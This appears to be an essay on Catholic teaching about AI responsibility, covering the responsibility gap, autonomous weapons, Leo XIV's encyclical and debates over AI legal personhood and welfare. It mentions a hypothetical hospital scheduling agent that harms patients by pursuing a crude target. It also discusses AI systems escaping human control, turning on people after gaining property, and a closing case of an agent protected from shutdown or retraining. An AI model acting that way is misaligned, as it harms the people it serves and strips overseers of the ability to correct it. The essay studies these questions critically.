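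One of his examples is an elevator that learns the traffic in a tall building. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevator isn't defective, because learning by trial and error involves some errors. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. An AI model that stops learning once it is released is not quite like his elevator, but its makers still cannot list in advance everything it will do.

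Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom to put on trial:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the risk. In any case, the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they can predict or control its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
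- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as with artillery that may miss. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control the choice.
- The machine cannot take the blame, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame.

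The dicasteries might reply that no machine is autonomous in Sparrow's strong sense. That weakens his comparison with grown children but does not answer Matthias, whose argument requires only that humans lack control. Denying that machines are moral agents even helps create the responsibility gap, because it rules out blaming the machine.

The dicasteries also conceded much of what Matthias's argument depends on. They wrote that developers design AI to "make certain choices autonomously" (3). They accepted that neural networks make it hard to determine who is responsible for a bad outcome (44), that AI sometimes follows paths humans cannot reconstruct, and that human control over it may diminish (45). They also said that no one person can fully oversee the data these systems use (53), and that people cannot always predict the effects of AI at the start (110).

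### Responsibility as a duty

These concessions don't refute *Antiqua et nova*, because it doesn't claim that some human foresees everything AI does. It presents human responsibility as a duty, saying it is "important" that ultimate responsibility rests with human decision-makers (44) and that regulators "should" keep legal entities accountable (46). It also asks readers to understand responsibility as care for others, "which is more than simply accounting for results achieved" (47). Responsibility in this sense begins before anything has gone wrong, as a parent's does for a child.

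The Church's teaching on blame requires a reading like this. According to the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's official summary of doctrine, a person is to blame for a bad effect only if it was foreseeable and the person could have avoided it (1737). Ignorance can reduce or remove blame (1735). So a Catholic must agree with Matthias that nobody is guilty of a harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

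But the *Catechism* also limits this excuse. An accident can be a person's fault if it results from negligence about something they should have known or done (1736), as when a drunk driver kills someone (1737). The driver did not know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone, but he should have known that drunk driving kills people. Similarly, our hospital managers could not have predicted that the agent would push slow repliers down the list, but they could have predicted that an unsupervised program with a crude target would sooner or later hurt some patients. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against a particular error, but it is enough to make carelessness blameworthy, so the responsibility gap is narrower than he thought.

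Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. Either someone is indirectly to blame, like the drunk driver, or the event was an accident and no one is. They think the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine can cause harm but lacks the moral control it should possess or imitate, meaning the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They argue that people have a duty to close such gaps and list four ways to do so: making machines into moral agents, giving humans meaningful control, engineering for safety, and social control. The dicasteries would reject only the proposal to make machines into moral agents.

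This is the best available defence of the dicasteries' position, but "accident" is a broad term. Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in war, but he objected to a weapon with which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. If hospitals hand thousands of decisions to agents and a steady number of patients die with nobody at fault, it is little comfort to their families that each death was an accident.

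The law can help the families without finding anyone guilty. The dicasteries wanted regulation to keep legal entities accountable for "the use of AI and all its consequences" (46), and a court can make a hospital pay for harm the hospital could not have foreseen. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". A medical director could do the same for an AI agent. The families would then know whom to approach, but by the *Catechism*'s standard, signing would not make the director guilty of unforeseeable harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests holding accountable either the AI itself or an entity associated with it, such as its owner. The dicasteries could accept holding the owner accountable,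 but they could not accept that the AI is accountable in any moral sense.

All of these arrangements need institutions, which the dicasteries did not describe in detail. Filipović criticised them for leaving out politics, including the debate about global regulation, and for not discussing how to apply ethical principles to the design of actual systems. *Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility*, a Catholic commentary on the note, insists that human actors must remain identifiable, but doesn't explain how. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) is more practical. It proposes that developers make responsibility traceable throughout an agent's life, so that people can find the source of a decision and intervene. Such records would help to satisfy paragraph 44, though they cannot show that anyone could have known better. Legal progress has been slow. The European Union had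 planned an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to claim compensation, but AIhub notes that it has been withdrawn.

The reply shows that the dicasteries did not contradict themselves, but not that someone can always carry out the duty. If people cannot supervise a system well enough to answer for it, they should presumably not use it for anything important.

### Decisions reserved to humans

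The dicasteries drew that conclusion firmly for medicine and weapons. They wrote that people should never delegate treatment decisions to AI (74), and they repeated Francis's appeal to the G7 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (100). They also worried that remote warfare had already weakened people's sense of responsibility for the destruction it causes (99).

Sparrow also concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths. The dicasteries gave a different reason, that the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement (100). *Autonomous Killer Drones* makes a similar argument without theology. It argues that only subjects capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices, and that killer robots seem to lack that capacity. This argument has an advantage over Sparrow's because it would still apply if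 a general agreed to take the blame for every death.

The argument also applies to more decisions than the dicasteries wanted. Decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences are morally significant too, yet for social and economic decisions they asked only that people be "cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms" (94). Perhaps they thought life-and-death decisions were special, which would be reasonable, but they did not argue for it, and the example of our hospital's agent shows how easily a scheduling decision can become a decision about who lives.

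The dicasteries took a similar approach to existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten the survival of humanity. They wrote that it is a "small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that the danger "demands serious attention" (101). But they considered the misuse of AI by malicious people "more immediate and pressing" (102), because AI extends human power and people have used power to do harm throughout history.

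That is a good reason to worry about misuse, but not to worry less about losing control. In our hospital, the agent harmed patients even though nobody had bad intentions. A tool extends its user's power only while the user controls it, and the dicasteries had already written that control may diminish. They had also asked how people can keep AI working for human good and not against it (45), a question close to the one that worries existential risk researchers.

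## Pope Leo XIV, 2025–2026: the encyclical and the case against legal personhood for AI

Francis died in April 2025, three months after he approved *Antiqua et nova*. His successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum novarum* (1891) dealt with capital and labour in the Industrial Revolution. The new pope told the cardinals that AI raised comparable questions about human dignity, justice and work.

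Leo's early statements on AI stayed close to the note. In a June 2025 message to a gathering of Vatican officials and Silicon Valley executives, he wrote that access to data "must not be confused with intelligence". In November, according to USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025), he encouraged technologists and investors to build AI that would serve the Church's mission. In a message on communication, reported in USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*, he described machines as "powerful tools at our service" but warned against letting them override human creativity.

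Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. LaPresse (2026) counts five chapters and 245 numbered points. As an encyclical, it carries more authority than *Antiqua et nova*, the 2025 note. It also found readers outside the Church. In *Notes on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI*, the software developer Willison (2026) called it some of the clearest writing he had seen on the ethics of bringing AI into society.

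### Whether AI has experiences

Leo kept the note's central claim about machines. He wrote that AI systems have no body, experience, conscience or understanding, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean" (99).

Christopher Olah, who spoke at the encyclical's presentation, was less sure. He co-founded the AI company Anthropic and leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said that his team finds evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he did not know what this meant. Leo thanked him and, in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), accepted his "invitation to walk together".

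The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *RTMH* that Olah had endorsed the encyclical while disagreeing with its central point, paragraph 99. That slightly overstates the conflict. A state functionally mirrors fear if it does some of what fear does in a person, such as making the model avoid something, and it might do this without the model feeling anything. Leo could therefore accept all of Olah's findings. But Olah asked for "ongoing discernment" about the nature of AI models, a question Leo had already answered.

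### What the encyclical changes

In the paragraph before his answer, Leo wrote that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built" and that even their makers understand them poorly (98), which makes his answer harder to defend. Olah made the same comparison, saying that engineers design every part of an airplane but AI models "are grown". The comparison is accurate. Developers choose the data and the training method, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can tell what those numbers mean just by looking at them.

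If the makers know so little about what goes on inside a model, it is hard to see how anyone can be certain that none of it is experience. Leo's certainty, like the dicasteries', comes from a Christian account of what a person is and not from examining machines, so it gives people who reject that account no reason to accept paragraph 99.

Paragraph 98 does not excuse developers. A gardener is to blame if he plants a tree where it will obviously fall on the neighbour's house, even though he didn't design the tree. Likewise, a company that knows it understands its product poorly has more reason to test it and to be careful about where people use it.

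Leo also wrote that technology "is not simply a tool" (92). This is compatible with his statement in October that "machines are tools, not persons", because technology can change people's lives without being a person. A simple tool does nothing until someone picks it up. But once everyone in an office has a messaging program, managers expect faster replies, even from employees who hate it.

Leo went on to say that a system can be wrong by design (104). The Vatican dicasteries had come close to saying this in 2025, when they asked people to judge the means a system uses and the view of the person built into it, but Leo was blunter. Suppose a company designs a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, and trains it to discourage them from going out. The chatbot could do harm even when used as intended, so telling customers to use it wisely would not address the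 problem.

The encyclical's most original point is about alignment, which means making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. Leo wrote that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values (107). If one company succeeded completely and a billion people used its model, its staff would have decided for all of them what counts as a fair account of a war or good advice about a marriage. Better alignment would give the staff more power. Olah conceded a similar point at the presentation, saying that what character developers give a model is a question for religion, philosophy and society at large.

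The technical side of alignment still matters, since a model that ignores everyone's values is no safer than one that follows a few people's. Leo's point is also incomplete by Catholic standards. The Church does not believe that a majority can make a moral claim true, so values chosen by billions of people could still be wrong. Leo needs both wider participation and a moral standard independent of it, and non-Catholics will find the participation easier to accept.

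### Values without moral agency

In paragraph 198, Leo rejected the idea of "artificial moral agents" and wrote that people must not entrust lethal decisions to machines. But he also approved of instilling values in AI and of letting models set boundaries. This looks inconsistent, because a model that refuses an order against its values seems to act as a moral agent would.

The paragraph makes sense if Leo was denying that the model is responsible. Developers can train a model to refuse to help make nerve gas, and they are then responsible for the limits they set. The model doesn't need a conscience for this to work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who deny that responsibility gaps exist, wrote that a machine should possess or *imitate* moral control, and Leo apparently accepts the imitation. This also partly answers Mark Graves's complaint about the 2025 note, that AI systems need moral guidance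 built into them.

Leo's position also treats refusing to kill differently from deciding to kill. Suppose an officer asks an AI system to confirm a strike on a building, and the system refuses because the building looks like a school. If the system is wrong, the officer can usually check and overrule it, but nobody could undo the deaths if the system had launched a mistaken strike itself. That is a good reason to let machines refuse more freely than they act, though not in every case. A defence system that refuses to shoot down an incoming missile can also lead to deaths, and there may be no time to overrule it.

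It is harder to explain why applying boundaries is not a kind of moral judgement. No set of rules can list every building that counts as a school, or specify exactly when a chemistry question becomes a request for a weapon, so a model has to weigh cases its developers never saw. Leo can say that the model only imitates judgement, but he relies on that imitation more than the dicasteries did, since they mainly advised leaving such decisions to humans. He also has to accept that a model with boundaries will sometimes disobey its user, so human oversight cannot mean that the model does whatever the user says.

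### Weapons and the Geneva talks

Leo wrote that AI must be "disarmed" (110). The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he came to this view after talking with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. Leo seems to take the loss of control over AI more seriously than the dicasteries did, since they had considered misuse more pressing.

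In October Leo summarised his criteria for the use of force (198–200) as a demand for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", and applied it to all decisions affecting human life or freedom. This rules out some arrangements an army might call human control. Suppose an AI system produces a list of targets and an officer has twenty seconds to approve each one. The oversight is not informed if the officer cannot find out why a name is on the list, and it is not effective if there is no time to object. It is responsible only if an identifiable person answers for the strike afterwards. Leo himself warned that a person on a target list may become "a mere data point".

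He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties can act only by consensus, and Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The states took only the small step of agreeing to talks aimed at regulating these weapons by 2028.

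On 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they chose the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the process should establish which weapons states can forbid under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Even if the talks succeed, the instrument may therefore permit some of the weapons that Leo wants to ban.

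### The address of 30 October 2026

After the encyclical, Leo addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network on human dignity and AI in August, and in September he argued at UNESCO that AI can correlate data but cannot answer the question of what life means (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

His clearest short statement came on 30 October, when he spoke to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. Leo XIV (2026), in *To Participants in the Meeting Promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life*, began with Francis's warning to the G7 that no machine should choose to take a human life, which he said was more timely than ever. He then made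 five points, which Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, reproduces in English:

1. The future of AI is not predetermined. People can guide, change or reject its applications, and a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences they cannot foresee or control.
2. Machines are tools, not persons. Giving them rights or legal personhood risks hiding human responsibility.
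3. People must never delegate certain decisions, including decisions about the use of force.
4. AI must serve the common good, and its benefits should reach those most in need.
5. The most urgent need is for institutions, especially international ones, that can put known ethical principles into practice.

The last point addresses a weakness in the earlier teaching, which had many principles but few ways to enforce them. Leo asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people harmed by AI. But he did not name an institution to provide them or say what powers it would need, and the Geneva talks soon showed how easily a few powerful states can hold up an international agreement.

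Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, endorsed all five of Leo's points and called him "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reports similar praise from Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Both already thought the industry was on the wrong path, so their praise is not evidence that Leo persuaded anyone who disagreed with him.

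### Legal personhood

Leo gave two reasons for refusing to treat AI systems as persons. He first quoted paragraph 99, which says that they do not have experiences. He then argued that giving them rights or legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave the victims of harm to confront "a faceless entity".

AI's lack of experience does not rule out legal personhood, which is the status of holding rights and duties in law. Companies have this status, although nobody thinks they feel pain. The Church's canon law also recognises "juridic persons", including dioceses and parishes, which can own property. Leo knows this, as he has a doctorate in canon law. His case against legal personhood for AI therefore has to rest on responsibility.

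The case against legal personhood for AI is serious. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent, which moved patients down the waiting list if they were slow to reply, is a legal person. The hospital could then tell the families of patients who died to sue the agent, which owns only what the hospital has given it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) raised the same kind of problem in *Of, for, and by the people* and concluded that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs any moral interests that personhood might protect.

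Yet some people have proposed legal personhood to make sure that victims are paid. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. A law could require the hospital's agent to carry insurance and keep the hospital liable as well. That might help the families, who may now have to prove that a particular person was careless. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a practical arrangement of this kind.

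So whether personhood hides responsibility depends on the rules that come with it, and Leo was right to speak only of a risk. But it is not clear what personhood would add, since legislators can require insurance without making the machine a person, as they do with cars. Insurance also wouldn't give the families everything Leo wants for them, because it can pay them without anyone having to explain what happened or admit fault.

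In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein defend some legal rights for AI for a different reason. They argue that if a highly capable AI's goals conflict with ours, each side could have strong reasons to attack the other. If the AI could make contracts, own property and sue, it would have more to gain from trading with people. This argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, so paragraph 99 doesn't answer it. But owning property would also make the AI more powerful if it later decided that trade no longer suited it.

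### Protections short of personhood

Leo objected to "rights" for AI as well as to legal personhood. Three weeks before his address, on 8 October 2026, Anthropic had announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its AI models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

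Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has since called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026). He thinks telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

Leo's argument from responsibility gives no reason to oppose Anthropic's ban, because the ban restricts what users may do without shifting blame from humans to the model. Similarly, animal cruelty laws forbid a man to torment his dog, but he may still have to pay if it bites someone.

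Leo could instead oppose the ban on the basis of paragraph 99, since nobody can be cruel to something that feels nothing. Even then, the Catholic tradition includes an argument for the ban. Aquinas thought cruelty to animals was bad partly because it could make people cruel to one another, and someone who spends hours tormenting a chatbot that begs for mercy might develop the same habit. Psychologists would have to establish whether this really happens. Leo might also worry that the ban encourages people to think of chatbots as persons. The *Catechism* says that causing animals to suffer needlessly is contrary to human dignity, but it also warns against giving them the affection due only to persons (2418).

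Suleyman's worry about control is closer to Leo's concerns, but it applies mainly to what developers teach their models. A company can forbid users to be cruel to a model without training the model to value its own welfare, although the model may still learn about the policy from public text.

Leo's argument is much stronger against protections that would limit what a model's owners can do. If the scheduling agent had a legal right not to be switched off or retrained, the law would forbid the hospital to stop it from harming more patients, and it would be unfair to hold people responsible for that harm.
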